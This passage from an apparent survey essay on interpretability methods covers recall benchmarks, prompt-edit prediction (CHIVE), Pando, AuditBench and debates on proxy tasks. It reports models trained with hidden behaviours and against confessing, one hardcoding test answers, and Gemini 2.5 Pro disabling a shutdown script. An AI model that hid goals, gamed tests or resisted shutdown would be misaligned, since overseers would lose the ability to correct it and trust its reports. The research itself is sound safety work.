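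Recurrent models still have this weakness, and it takes the form one would expect from how induction heads work. Lindqvist and Orvieto looked at rare tokens whose first mention was at least 512 tokens back. When the same token preceded both mentions, the recurrent models' loss was 0.52 to 0.85 higher than attention's. When the preceding tokens differed, leaving no exact match for an induction head to use, the gap was only 0.02 to 0.20.

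The language models seem to fall short mainly because ordinary training gives them too little reason to learn to recall as much as they could, not because they have too little memory. In small MQAR experiments, the number of pairs a layer could recall grew in proportion to the size of its state, which implied that one layer of the language models should recall about 3,600. When the researchers trained single layers of that size on 4,096 pairs, DeltaNet recalled 3,442 and simple linear attention 3,018. For only the last fifth of the language models' training, the researchers repeated sentences in the text and gave more weight to tokens that benefit from distant context. This closed the long-distance gap with a normally trained attention model but made general language modelling slightly worse. MQAR can therefore show how much a layer can recall when trained to do so, but designers also need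 to check how much it recalls after ordinary training.

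## Predicting model behaviour with and without interpretability tools

A task like MQAR helps a designer predict how well an architecture will recall information. Interpretability tools should help with narrower predictions about what a particular trained model will do. Someone who knows why a model gave an answer should be able to tell whether it would give the same answer to a slightly different prompt.

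Researchers call this standard counterfactual simulatability: a good explanation helps its reader predict what the model will do when the input changes. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied it to the explanations that language models give for their own answers. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. For a set $C$ of changed questions to which the explanation implies an answer,

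$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x' \in C} \mathbf{1}\big[h(x') = o_{x'}\big],$$

where $h(x')$ is the answer the reader expects and $o_{x'}$ is the one the model gives. GPT-4 said it was hard to find a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Muslim countries rarely eat pork, then said that pork belly was not hard to find there. Precision was only about 80% on yes-or-no questions, and the explanations that people found more plausible were no more precise.

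*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) compares predictions made with and without the explanation, because precision alone doesn't show that the explanation helped. The reader might have guessed right without it. The same comparison works for interpretability tools.

### Predicting the effect of a prompt edit

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, ran this comparison on behaviours that nobody had planted. Their automated pipeline, CHIVE, gives a model thousands of prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations, and collects 30 responses to each. Claude Opus 4.6 flags unexpected behaviours. An agent then edits the prompt, collects another 30 responses and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. It usually tries 10 to 15 edits before proposing a cause, and a judge checks the proposal against the results.

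In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain code in which `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 11. It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. The function's two parameters had the misleading names `max` and `min`, and when the agent renamed them `a` and `b`, the error appeared in only 1 of 30. Removing the surrounding code made almost no difference.

CHIVE finds such causes by search, without looking inside the model, for about $2 per investigation. The researchers turned its results into a prediction test. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, reads the conversation and estimates the probability that a given edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the answers clear, the test includes only edits that changed the frequency by at least 50 points or by at most 15. The edits that made little difference are still plausible candidates,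 because the agent had chosen to test them.

Some predictors could also make up to five calls to one of three tools:

- An activation oracle, the kind of tool Anthropic used to look for unexpressed awareness of testing in Claude Opus 4.6, is a copy of the target model with extra training to answer questions about activations. As *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains, the target's activation $h$ enters the oracle at a placeholder token, where the oracle's own activation $r$ becomes $r + \lVert r\rVert\, h/\lVert h\rVert$.
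- A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two further copies of the model. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description. It resembles an SAE with a passage of text in place of the list of features.
- The SAE tool lists the 15 most active features at each chosen token, with automatically written descriptions.

The table shows AUC on 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B.

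| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The tools also didn't help with a smaller target model, a model that reasons before answering, or the full set of claims before quality filtering.

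Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of tool calls and the number of tokens per call, but the difference in AUC stayed between −0.012 and +0.004 and was never distinguishable from zero. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool, which produced no gain either.

### Features without causes

The tools changed the predictors' yes-or-no answers on 8% to 16% of claims, so the predictors were not simply ignoring them. Some of these changes were improvements. In one case, Gemma had recommended MiniLM, which cannot generate text, for building a chatbot. The NLA's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that generate text from models that don't, so the predictor correctly doubted that a reminder about the chatbot's purpose would help.

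In another case, Gemma looked up the Twitch channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from a default setting in another tool's description. The NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect.

Karvonen and colleagues think the tools failed because their outputs contain features but not causes. The outputs usually included both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but both were already available to the predictor in the conversation. Among 479 claims where the edit changed the behaviour, the causal link appeared in the NLA's output for only three (0.6%). Reading its descriptions of every token in the conversation raised this to 1.2%.

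Vaguer hints were more common, appearing for 47% of the edits that mattered and 30% of those that didn't, but adding them to the predictions made from the conversation raised AUC by only 0.001. When predictors had no explicit link, they often changed their answer to "no effect". For the NLA, this lowered accuracy on edits that mattered from 73% to 63% and raised it on the others from 74% to 81%.

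The way these tools learn may explain the missing links. An NLA is trained to describe an activation well enough for it to be rebuilt from the description, which doesn't require working out what the activation will cause. The researchers leave open whether the causal information is in the activations at all. If it isn't, a tool would have to use the weights or the circuit to find it.

### Recovering a planted decision rule

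*Pando*, a benchmark by Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (April 2026), includes tools that estimate causal effects. The benchmark uses 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuned to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from a description with ten fields. Each copy learned a different decision tree that used one to four of the fields. For example, a tree might check whether oversight is low, then whether logging is off, then whether estimated risk is above 70.

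The researchers also controlled what the models said about their decisions. A third of them learned to explain the true rule, a third learned no explanations, and a third learned to cite a false rule based on other fields. Without this control, a tool could seem useful only because nobody had asked the model the right question. Suppose $D$ is a set of example decisions, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new case and $Y$ the model's decision on it. Zhong and colleagues prove that the tool can raise the best possible accuracy by at most

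$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)},$$

where $I$ measures how much the tool's output reveals about the decision to someone who already has the rest. If $I$ is 0.02, the gain is at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. If the explanation already reveals the whole rule, $I$ is zero and no tool can help.

In the test, GPT-5.1 received ten of the model's decisions, usually with one other source of information, and proposed a rule to explain them. GPT-4.1 then applied that rule to 90 new cases. The last column of the table is an F1 score, which is higher when the proposed rule includes more of the right fields and fewer wrong ones.

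| Added to the ten examples | Accuracy, no explanations | Accuracy, true explanations | Accuracy, false explanations | Right fields (F1), no explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% | 61.6% |
| The model's own explanations | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% | 65.7% |
| Relevance patching (RelP) | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% | 78.4% |
| Ordinary gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% | 73.6% |
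| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% | 63.2% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% | 62.1% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% | 60.2% |

Asking the model worked best when it explained itself truthfully. Otherwise, the gradient methods did best, and the other tools did about as well as using no tool. The gradient methods measure how much the gap between the scores for "yes" and "no" would change with each word of the input, then add up the results for each field. RelP is a version of attribution patching with a modified backward pass. The logit lens converts activations from the middle layers directly into token scores, and circuit tracing looks for chains of features that connect the input to the output.

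RelP's advantage was about ten points when GPT-5.1 saw only three examples. It was small for the most complicated rules, where every method was 57% to 61% accurate. RelP still identified the fields in those rules much better than the examples alone did, but GPT-5.1 also needed the exact thresholds and the order of the checks to predict the model's behaviour.

To find out why gradients did better, Zhong and colleagues measured what each tool's scores depended on. Whether a field belonged to the rule explained 56% of the variation in RelP's scores, 19% for ordinary gradients, and only about 2% for the logit lens. Which field was being scored explained 47% of the variation in the logit lens's scores, regardless of the rule the model had learned. SAE scores separated relevant fields from irrelevant ones no better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.5, compared with 0.90 for RelP.

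This fits the diagnosis from CHIVE. A model represents a car's colour whether or not the colour affects its decision, so a tool that reads representations will show the colour either way. A gradient estimates how the output would change if the input changed, so it approximates an intervention, although CHIVE did not test gradients.

*Pando* is an easy setting for gradients because each field corresponds to particular words in the prompt. The SAEs were at a disadvantage because they came from an existing collection for the original Gemma-2 and may have had no features for the new rules.

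A simple search that didn't use the model's internals did almost as well as RelP. It generated 200,000 random decision trees, discarded those that contradicted the ten examples, and let the rest vote on each new case. Its accuracy was 77.1% with no explanations, 76.3% with true ones and 78.5% with false ones. The search had an advantage because it considered only decision trees, and the rule was a decision tree. In this test, knowing the form of the rule therefore helped nearly as much as access to the model's internals.

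### An automated research loop

Zhong and colleagues also asked a coding agent, Claude Code, to improve on these methods. It ran 78 experiments in about 25 hours, for about $600, and developed its ideas only on the car-buying models that gave no explanations. On those models, its best method reached 82.7% accuracy, against 80.7% for RelP. That method beat RelP by 1.4 points on the other two decision problems and by 0.8 on models that gave false explanations. Most of these differences are within the margin of error, although the gains in identifying the right fields were somewhat larger.

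The agent adopted RelP within five minutes. Most of its later improvements changed how it used the scores, such as checking simple candidate rules against the examples and showing GPT-5.1 only the four highest-scoring fields. It discarded more than 45 other attempts, including several with SAE features and attention weights, and found no new source of information about the model. As with AlphaEvolve and the Gemini probes, a long automated search produced something close to a method people had already designed.

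### Audits in which the tools helped

White-box tools, which have access to a model's internals, have done better in audits, where an investigator looks for a behaviour that someone has deliberately trained into a model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 such models, built from Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and was further trained not to confess it. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 talks to the model and then makes ten guesses about the behaviour. With chat alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs.

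White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker form of training against confession. With the stronger form, the tools lowered success by 3 to 4 points. They helped most clearly with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. With chat alone, the agent identified this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs. With an SAE, it succeeded in 8, because it saw features related to AI governance and then asked about policy. With an activation oracle, it succeeded in 14.

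But two methods that don't use the target's internals each found the same behaviour in 15 of 16 runs. These methods have a second model write many varied prompts, run the target on all of them, and show the agent the results, which amounts to a broad search over prompts. The best one, which has the target continue raw text outside the chat format, succeeded in 58.0% of all runs, more than any white-box tool.

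Sheshadri and colleagues also describe earlier studies with positive results. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, an agent that compared activations before and after fine-tuning identified the subject of the training data much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model.

Karvonen and colleagues explain why the tools helped in these audits but not in CHIVE. Narrow training leaves something in the activations that doesn't belong in the conversation. If a model has learned to keep a word secret, an auditor can look for concepts active just before it answers that appear nowhere in the prompt. The causes CHIVE finds are in the prompt, where a predictor can read them without any tool.

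The value of white-box tools also depends on how much a model's output reveals. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an agent tried to find biases that researchers had planted in models. Its success without internal access correlated strongly (0.79) with how often the models mentioned the bias in their reasoning. White-box tools have the most room to help when the output reveals little, but *Pando* suggests that many of them don't help much even then.

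### Why these tests may undervalue the tools

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run the model can answer their test questions without a tool, by trying the edit. Interpretability tools are most useful when no clean experiment is possible, for example when researchers want to know whether a model's unspoken suspicion that it was being tested affected its behaviour. Any test with known answers will leave out most such cases.

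The researchers also did not allow steering or activation patching, because these would come too close to running the experiment. CHIVE is therefore not evidence against results like those for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where researchers steered the model and its behaviour changed.

A summary of the work notes that most of CHIVE's behaviours are simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a story. A model that writes code to fool a grader may represent what it is doing more clearly. Anthropic also uses these tools in its system cards to report what a model knew or believed, for example that its code was concealing misbehaviour. Such claims can be worth knowing even if they predict nothing, but they often imply a prediction. Learning that a model thought it was allowed to bypass a permission check is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the check without that belief.

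Applied investigators can also concentrate on unusually specific or surprising outputs, whereas CHIVE measures the average case. However, the most striking of many outputs will sometimes be a fluke. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive, and reporting how much a reader could have learned from the conversation alone.

Another defence of the tools is that they are for generating hypotheses, which other methods can then test. Karvonen and colleagues checked the four published cases in which an NLA had revealed the cause of a strange behaviour. They described each behaviour, without its cause, to two older Claude models that could not have read about the cases. In at least 60% of attempts, the published cause was among the model's first three guesses. Four cases is a very small sample, and a cause is easier to guess once someone has noticed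 and described the behaviour.

The agents may also be bad at using the tools. In *AuditBench*, one model cheated by hardcoding the answers to test cases. An SAE showed features about the format of programming-contest problems, but the agent still asked generic questions about coding and missed the behaviour. The 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes making these tools useful to agents as an open challenge.

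### Training a model to predict itself

The experiments on which the tools did poorly also provided good training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B on roughly 37,000 and 40,000 claims, respectively, about how prompt edits would change each model's own behaviour. On new claims, both models improved substantially and came within 0.03 AUC of Claude Opus 4.8.

The training also helped with a task it had not included. The researchers showed the models personal disputes from Reddit in which the user had added an opinion about who was at fault, then asked whether removing the opinion would change the model's verdict. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered yes every time. Afterwards, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the verdict would really change and 9% of those where it wouldn't. It did better than Opus 4.8, for which the figures were 67% and 12%.

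When the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same claims about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the reverse was also true. The models had apparently learned general patterns from thousands of experiments, which any similar model could learn from the same data. Their success at predicting their own behaviour therefore doesn't mean that they learned to examine their own workings.

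Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. The larger model's accuracy at recognising when a hint had influenced its answer rose from 0.59 to 0.68, but the smaller model's did not improve. On other behaviours, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' ordinary explanations raised the accuracy of predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. That study used classification decisions about data in tables, which are probably easier to explain than the odd behaviours that CHIVE looks for.

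## What the record implies for choosing research

Karvonen and colleagues' Qwen models became good at predicting the results of experiments by seeing thousands of earlier results. Researchers need a similar skill, research taste, to judge before the results are in which problems and methods to try. They presumably acquire it the same way, by guessing and finding out whether they were right.

Sweeps provide this kind of feedback quickly. If researchers write down before each sweep which layer they expect to steer best, they can check dozens of guesses in a month, whereas a project to reverse-engineer a model might settle one or two in a year. But guessing layers is a narrow skill, and what they learn on Llama 2 can be wrong for Qwen2.5. It's much harder to get feedback on whether a line of research is worth pursuing, and researchers disagree about where to look for it.

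### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) makes the best-known argument for search. Computation has become exponentially cheaper for decades, but researchers tend to plan as if the amount available to them will stay fixed. If it did, building in human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a system. That approach helps at first and then plateaus, while search and learning, the two general methods Sutton names, keep improving with more computation.

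His examples come from the history of AI. In 1997, a program based on massive search beat Kasparov at chess, while most computer-chess researchers were working on methods that used human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract.

Some interpretability results fit the pattern Sutton describes. EvoPress, for example, beat hand-made rules for how much to prune each layer. But Sutton is writing about knowledge of the task, such as how people play chess. The hypothesis that attention heads need somewhere to put unwanted attention is about the network, and the remedies it inspired, such as gates, build in no knowledge of language. His claim also concerns the long run, so an engineer with a fixed budget can't use it to decide what to do this month.

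SAEs don't fit the lesson well. They are a general learning method that uses a lot of computation and almost no human knowledge of concepts, yet a simple difference between average activations steered models better on AxBench. SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations accurately, which isn't what people wanted to use them for. More computation helps only if the training objective is close enough to the goal.

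Potts replies to Sutton that a proposal based on interpretability doesn't have to be a hand-built system. His example is positional encoding, the way a transformer represents the order of its tokens. Researchers studied the limitations of encoding each token's absolute position and found schemes that scaled better, which helped make today's very long contexts possible. He argues that scaling up the old scheme would not have been enough, and that the new ones made no assumptions about what the model should know.

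This is a good answer to the claim that analysis and scale are opposed. It is weaker evidence for mechanistic interpretability, because Potts counts informal analysis based on intuition and trial and error as interpretability, a standard that almost any careful engineering would meet. He also acknowledges that when GPT-4o became extremely flattering, people noticed from its behaviour, found the causes without any circuit analysis, and fixed the problem through further training and a new system prompt. In August 2025 he felt he had no success story for interpretability in safety. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on adversarial testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for the time when such tests begin to fail.

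### Simple methods and proxy tasks

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Google DeepMind, December 2025) explains why Neel Nanda and colleagues gave up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks. They now start from a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would help artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well, such as stopping models from acting differently when tested. Since they can't study future models, they then choose a proxy task, something measurable on today's models that should track progress towards that goal.

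They came to this view partly through their work on SAEs. For the first half of 2024, they mostly tried to improve the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and few active features. The trade-off improved, but nobody knew what a given reconstruction error meant for anything they wanted to do. They learned much more once they tried SAEs on particular tasks, including the probing tests that SAEs lost. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda concludes, as Peng and colleagues do, that SAEs are more useful for suggesting new hypotheses than for working with a known concept.

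The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing or reading a model's written reasoning, and developing something more complex only when these fail. Suppose a simple method takes time $a$ and works with probability $p$, while an elaborate one takes time $b$ and works with probability $q$. If the two are independent and either success would do, the expected time is $a + (1-p)b$ when the researcher starts with the simple one and $b + (1-q)a$ when they start with the other. The simple method should therefore come first whenever

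$$\frac{p}{a} > \frac{q}{b}.$$

If prompting takes a day and has a 20% chance of working, and a new technique takes 100 days and has a 90% chance, starting with prompting takes 81 days on average and starting with the technique takes about 100. So it makes sense to try the simple method first even if it will probably fail.

One of the team's own investigations shows how quickly this can work. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and had been told that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning showed that it was confused about which instruction took priority, though the behaviour had looked like self-preservation. When the researchers added that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied, and they stopped there without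 looking at activations. The same fix did not work every time on some of OpenAI's Codex models, so confusion may not fully explain the behaviour in other models.

Google DeepMind also cites Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and judges that the best vector came from a single pair of prompts. In his talk, Nanda dismisses the field's attempts at near-complete understanding as useless for that problem. This is a little harsh, since SAE features also worked in those experiments, though they didn't clearly beat the prompt-pair method, which takes an afternoon.

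The team still suggests exploring freely for a fixed period, ideally two weeks, and then looking for a proxy task that can confirm the findings. The task can be as simple as predicting the effect of an intervention and checking the prediction. A researcher who finds none may extend the period once. Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did the Sonnet work, finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the research. Google DeepMind accepts that this approach works for his team, but expects most researchers to need more structure.

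A year later, Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, and now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One of his reasons complicates the advice to start with simple methods. Newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their reasoning may reveal less. That would lower $p$ in the formula above for one of the easiest methods, and make tools that read activations more worthwhile.

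### When a proxy comes apart from the goal

The most serious objection to proxy tasks is Goodhart's law: a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that responds only to a model's explicit thought "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss every strategic deception.

Suppose a proxy score is the sum of how well a method serves the real goal and how well it exploits some quirk of the test. If the two are independent and normally distributed among the candidates, with equal variance, half of the winner's expected lead comes from the quirk. Adding more test questions with the same quirk would not reduce that share, whereas selection inflation shrinks as the evaluation data grow.

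In a real case from unlearning, edits at locations chosen by attribution patching seemed to erase facts until someone asked about them in another format. A team that swept over locations but tested in only one format could have chosen those edits and reported complete success.

Google DeepMind recommends that before adopting a proxy task, researchers ask whether success at it would convince them that they had made progress towards their North Star, the goal the proxy stands in for. Afterwards, they should keep looking for ways the proxy and the goal could diverge, test on different data, and replace the proxy if it stops tracking the goal. They should also check for side effects, such as a steering vector that creates the misbehaviour it seems to reveal. If no decent proxy exists yet, the team usually advises waiting for more capable models.

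These precautions are sensible, but they require someone to think of how a proxy could fail. Guo and colleagues tested other question formats because they suspected that the edits blocked only one route to the fact. Theory is useful here even to a researcher who wants to judge everything by results.

A second objection is that the most valuable discoveries may come from curiosity, and nobody can name a proxy task for them in advance. The Google DeepMind team concedes that this might be true and wants part of the field to follow curiosity. But curiosity-driven work already attracts plenty of people, so the team thinks the next researcher to join the field will probably do more good by being pragmatic.

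### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares testing a model from outside to debugging a program with print statements, each of which gives only a little information. Programmers who use a proper debugger often discover that they had been making several wrong assumptions. Looking inside the model would matter most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, for example when a model is either well behaved or only pretending to be.

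His other argument is that AGI may be very different from current models, and people who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working. He compares them to someone who fixes broken software by switching settings on and off until the problem disappears. The record offers some support for his argument. The best layer for steering differs between models, while the explanation of attention sinks correctly implied that diffusion language models would depend on them less.

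Gao agrees that research needs feedback, but thinks ambitious interpretability can supply its own. Researchers can replace a model's activations with ones simulated from their explanations, or remove everything outside a proposed circuit, and measure how much performance drops. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests he knows of, so the field has to use weaker tests and tighten them over time.

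Gao also points to progress. The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels. His team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, using a somewhat stricter test. But the team used new models trained to have few connections, and he only guesses that the approach will extend to existing models.

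The disagreement with Google DeepMind is about how much partial progress is worth. Nanda's team wants to judge reverse-engineering by its results on useful tasks, because it spent months improving a reconstruction score that turned out to be a weak indicator of usefulness. Gao's measures could have the same problem. A circuit that accounts for 90% of a behaviour may not help rule out deception if the deception is in the other 10%. But judging a long-term programme by what it can do today would also exclude work that becomes useful only near the end.

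A commenter on Gao's post doubts that the goal of ambitious interpretability can be reached, since an AI absorbs more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind. Fully justifying even one answer would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model undermines it. Another commenter defends the ambitious approach, arguing that simple monitoring may encourage models to hide what they are doing and that deeper understanding might be harder to evade.

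Recent work on neurons has made the goal look more reachable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can understand most neurons directly, in models with up to trillions of parameters. He now thinks superposition was the wrong explanation for the muddled neurons in InceptionV1, an early image model that was part of the reason researchers came to see networks as tangled. After ordinary improvements to its architecture, with no change in size or training data, he finds 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret.

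If he is right, researchers spent years building dictionaries to untangle something they could have studied as it was. Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether single neurons are useful in practice in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons were usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples at detecting harmful text, but they steered models about as well as trained methods, without labels or extra training. Defenders of ambitious interpretability can therefore also benefit from trying the simplest option first.

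### Judging research by what it lets people do

Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), propose a standard for the whole field. They call interpretability work actionable if it informs a decision that has a goal outside interpretability and that people would not have made otherwise. They rate work on two scales, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies an action, from a vague remark that it "could inform safety research" to full implementation details. Validation is how well someone has tested whether the action helps.

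Their criteria for methods that change a model's output include beating ordinary baselines such as prompting and fine-tuning, not just other interpretability methods. The effect should also carry over to other models and random seeds without harming unrelated abilities. For tools that inform users, they want evidence that people make better decisions. They don't expect all research to meet these standards at once, and they regard exploratory work as essential.

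Very few of the methods covered here would pass every test. The baseline requirement alone rules out SAE steering on AxBench. It is harder to check whether an engineer without the theory would have done the same thing, but a comparison with a sweep can help. If a short sweep over which tokens to keep would have led to StreamingLLM, the theory of attention sinks deserves less credit for it.

Orgad and colleagues also argue that successful applications are evidence that an insight is real. Their examples of well-validated work include model editing based on the idea that the multilayer perceptron acts as a memory. ROME is one such editing method, but its success on individual facts turned out to have almost nothing to do with where causal tracing located them. Actionability is a good test of whether research is useful, but a method can work for reasons its inventors didn't expect.

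### What cheap research agents change

AI agents can now run interpretability experiments for very little money. CHIVE's investigations, for example, cost about $2 each. This makes sweeps cheaper, but also forming and testing hypotheses, so it isn't obvious which approach benefits more.

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents search for features in a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Each of its 20 tasks gives an agent a concept, such as the Portuguese language or tax filing, and asks it to find the best feature for that concept among 131,072 in an SAE for Gemma-2-9B. The agent writes its own test texts, checks which features respond, and compares candidates for as long as it chooses. It then submits one feature, which the benchmark compares with one chosen by experts.

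The score has three equally weighted parts. If $r_f$ and $r_{\text{exp}}$ are the average positions of the agent's and the experts' features when all features are ranked by how strongly they respond to the concept, then

$$\text{Rank} = 100 \times \frac{2r_{\text{exp}}}{r_f + r_{\text{exp}}}.$$

If the experts' feature averages 2nd place and the agent's 6th, the score is 50. The activation score measures how well the feature separates texts that express the concept from others, including easily confused ones such as English texts about Portuguese. It is $100 \times (2\,\text{AUC} - 1)$, with a minimum of zero. The steering score measures how much more of the concept appears in the model's answers when the feature is turned up than with no steering or steering in a random direction, whichever produces more of the concept.

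| Chosen by | Overall | Rank | Activation | Steering | Texts written | Features tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 85.6 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 | – | – |
| Kimi K3 | 65.8 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 39 | 32 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.4 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 78 | 80 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.9 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62 | 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.3 | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 | 115 | 20 |

The agents were nearly as good as the experts at finding features that detect a concept, but only about half as good at finding ones that steer. Part of this gap comes from the design. During the search, agents could measure how features responded to text but could not try steering with them, whereas some of the experts' features were already used for steering. The result fits the earlier evidence that good detectors often steer badly, but it doesn't show that agents would choose badly if they could test steering directly.

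More searching did not reliably help either. Kimi K3 did as well as Claude Opus 5 with half as many texts and fewer than half as many candidates. The quality of the tests mattered more. When looking for a feature for cats, Opus 5 found one that responded strongly to sentences about the animal (32.9). It then tested the feature on "Copycat killer" (44.0) and "Catalytic converter" (24.5). These responses showed that the feature was detecting the letters "cat", so Opus 5 chose the experts' feature instead.

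Agents also misread their own results. When looking for a Portuguese feature, Opus 5 wrote matching sentences in three languages, then submitted a feature that responded more to the English version (4.50) than to the Portuguese one (3.81). It scored 13.9 on that task. GLM-5.2, looking for a feature for clinical symptoms, got a response of 70.25 to a medical history that mentioned no symptoms and dismissed the response as negligible.

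A simple automatic check could have caught the Portuguese mistake by rejecting any feature that responds more to a control than to its target. Writing such checks before an agent starts would be wise, because few people will read the logs of a thousand experiments. Scores on the benchmark rise with general ability (rank correlation 0.80), so newer models will probably make fewer of these errors.

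Better agents won't fix a bad metric, though. GPT-5.6 Sol's feature for Portuguese steered slightly better than the experts' (88.8 to 85.0) and separated the test texts perfectly, but its overall score was only 64.2 because many other features responded more strongly to Portuguese. Someone who wanted to steer the model and chose by overall score would have rejected the better feature. As trials become easier to run, choosing what to measure becomes a larger part of the work.

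### When to sweep and when to theorise

The choice depends first on the cost of a trial. Suppose a sweep covers $K$ options at a cost of $c$ each, and a theory that takes effort $T$ to develop would cut the options to $k$. If researchers will use the resulting rule $m$ times, theorising first saves effort when

$$T < m\,(K-k)\,c,$$

ignoring any loss from discarding the best option. Hundia and colleagues' formula cut a steering sweep from 110 runs to 15. If each run took a minute, a 40-hour week spent deriving such a formula would pay off only after about 25 behaviours. An engineer with one behaviour to steer should just run the sweep. But when each trial means training a large language model, a week of thought can pay for itself by ruling out a single bad design.

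When trials take little compute and the metric is trustworthy, sweeping usually makes sense even if the goal is understanding, because the results show what needs explaining. Qiu and colleagues worked out why their best gate succeeded only after comparing about 30 variants. When full-size trials take too much compute, small ones can replace them, but it helps to have a reason to think the results will carry over, since those from MiniMax's small hybrids did not.

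Some sets of options, such as all the ways to prune a large model, are too big to sweep with any amount of compute, so researchers need a theory to narrow them first.

Theory should come first when there is no trustworthy metric, because a sweep will find whatever scores well on the metric it uses. This applies to unlearning, where a fact can survive in a form that the test doesn't detect, and to any evaluation that a model might recognise as a test. A theory that doesn't explain the whole model is enough if it identifies ways a good score could be misleading, so that researchers can test for them.

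The same applies when a system will face conditions missing from the test data. For example, a sweep on short prompts would not have revealed why the Gemini probes failed on long ones. If data from the new conditions exist, training on them may be simpler, though it can take much more compute.

Labelled data can be the limiting factor even when computation is plentiful. With only a handful of positive examples, it is better to fix the settings in advance from theory or from earlier sweeps on similar problems.

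When every option in a sweep fails and adding more of the same kind is unlikely to help, it is a good time to look inside the model. Bright spots in DINOv2's attention maps led researchers to add registers, which a sweep over the usual training settings would not have included.

A theory may also require a new tool that takes a lot of work to develop, as superposition did with SAEs. Before spending a year on the tool, researchers should look for the prediction that is easiest to test and would fail if the theory were wrong, and test it against the simplest baseline they can find.

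## What success and failure show about understanding

Such a test can show that a tool works or that a sweep beats the theory. Researchers need more evidence to conclude that the theory behind the tool is right in the first case, or that nobody understands the model in the second.

### When a tool works

Suppose a researcher believes that a model computes at layer 12 how formal a text should be, and steering at layer 12 changes the tone. If the belief is right, steering there might have a 90% chance of working. But a strong push at almost any middle layer might change the tone, so the chance could be 75% even if the belief is wrong. If the researcher was 50% confident before the experiment, this result should raise that to only about 55%.

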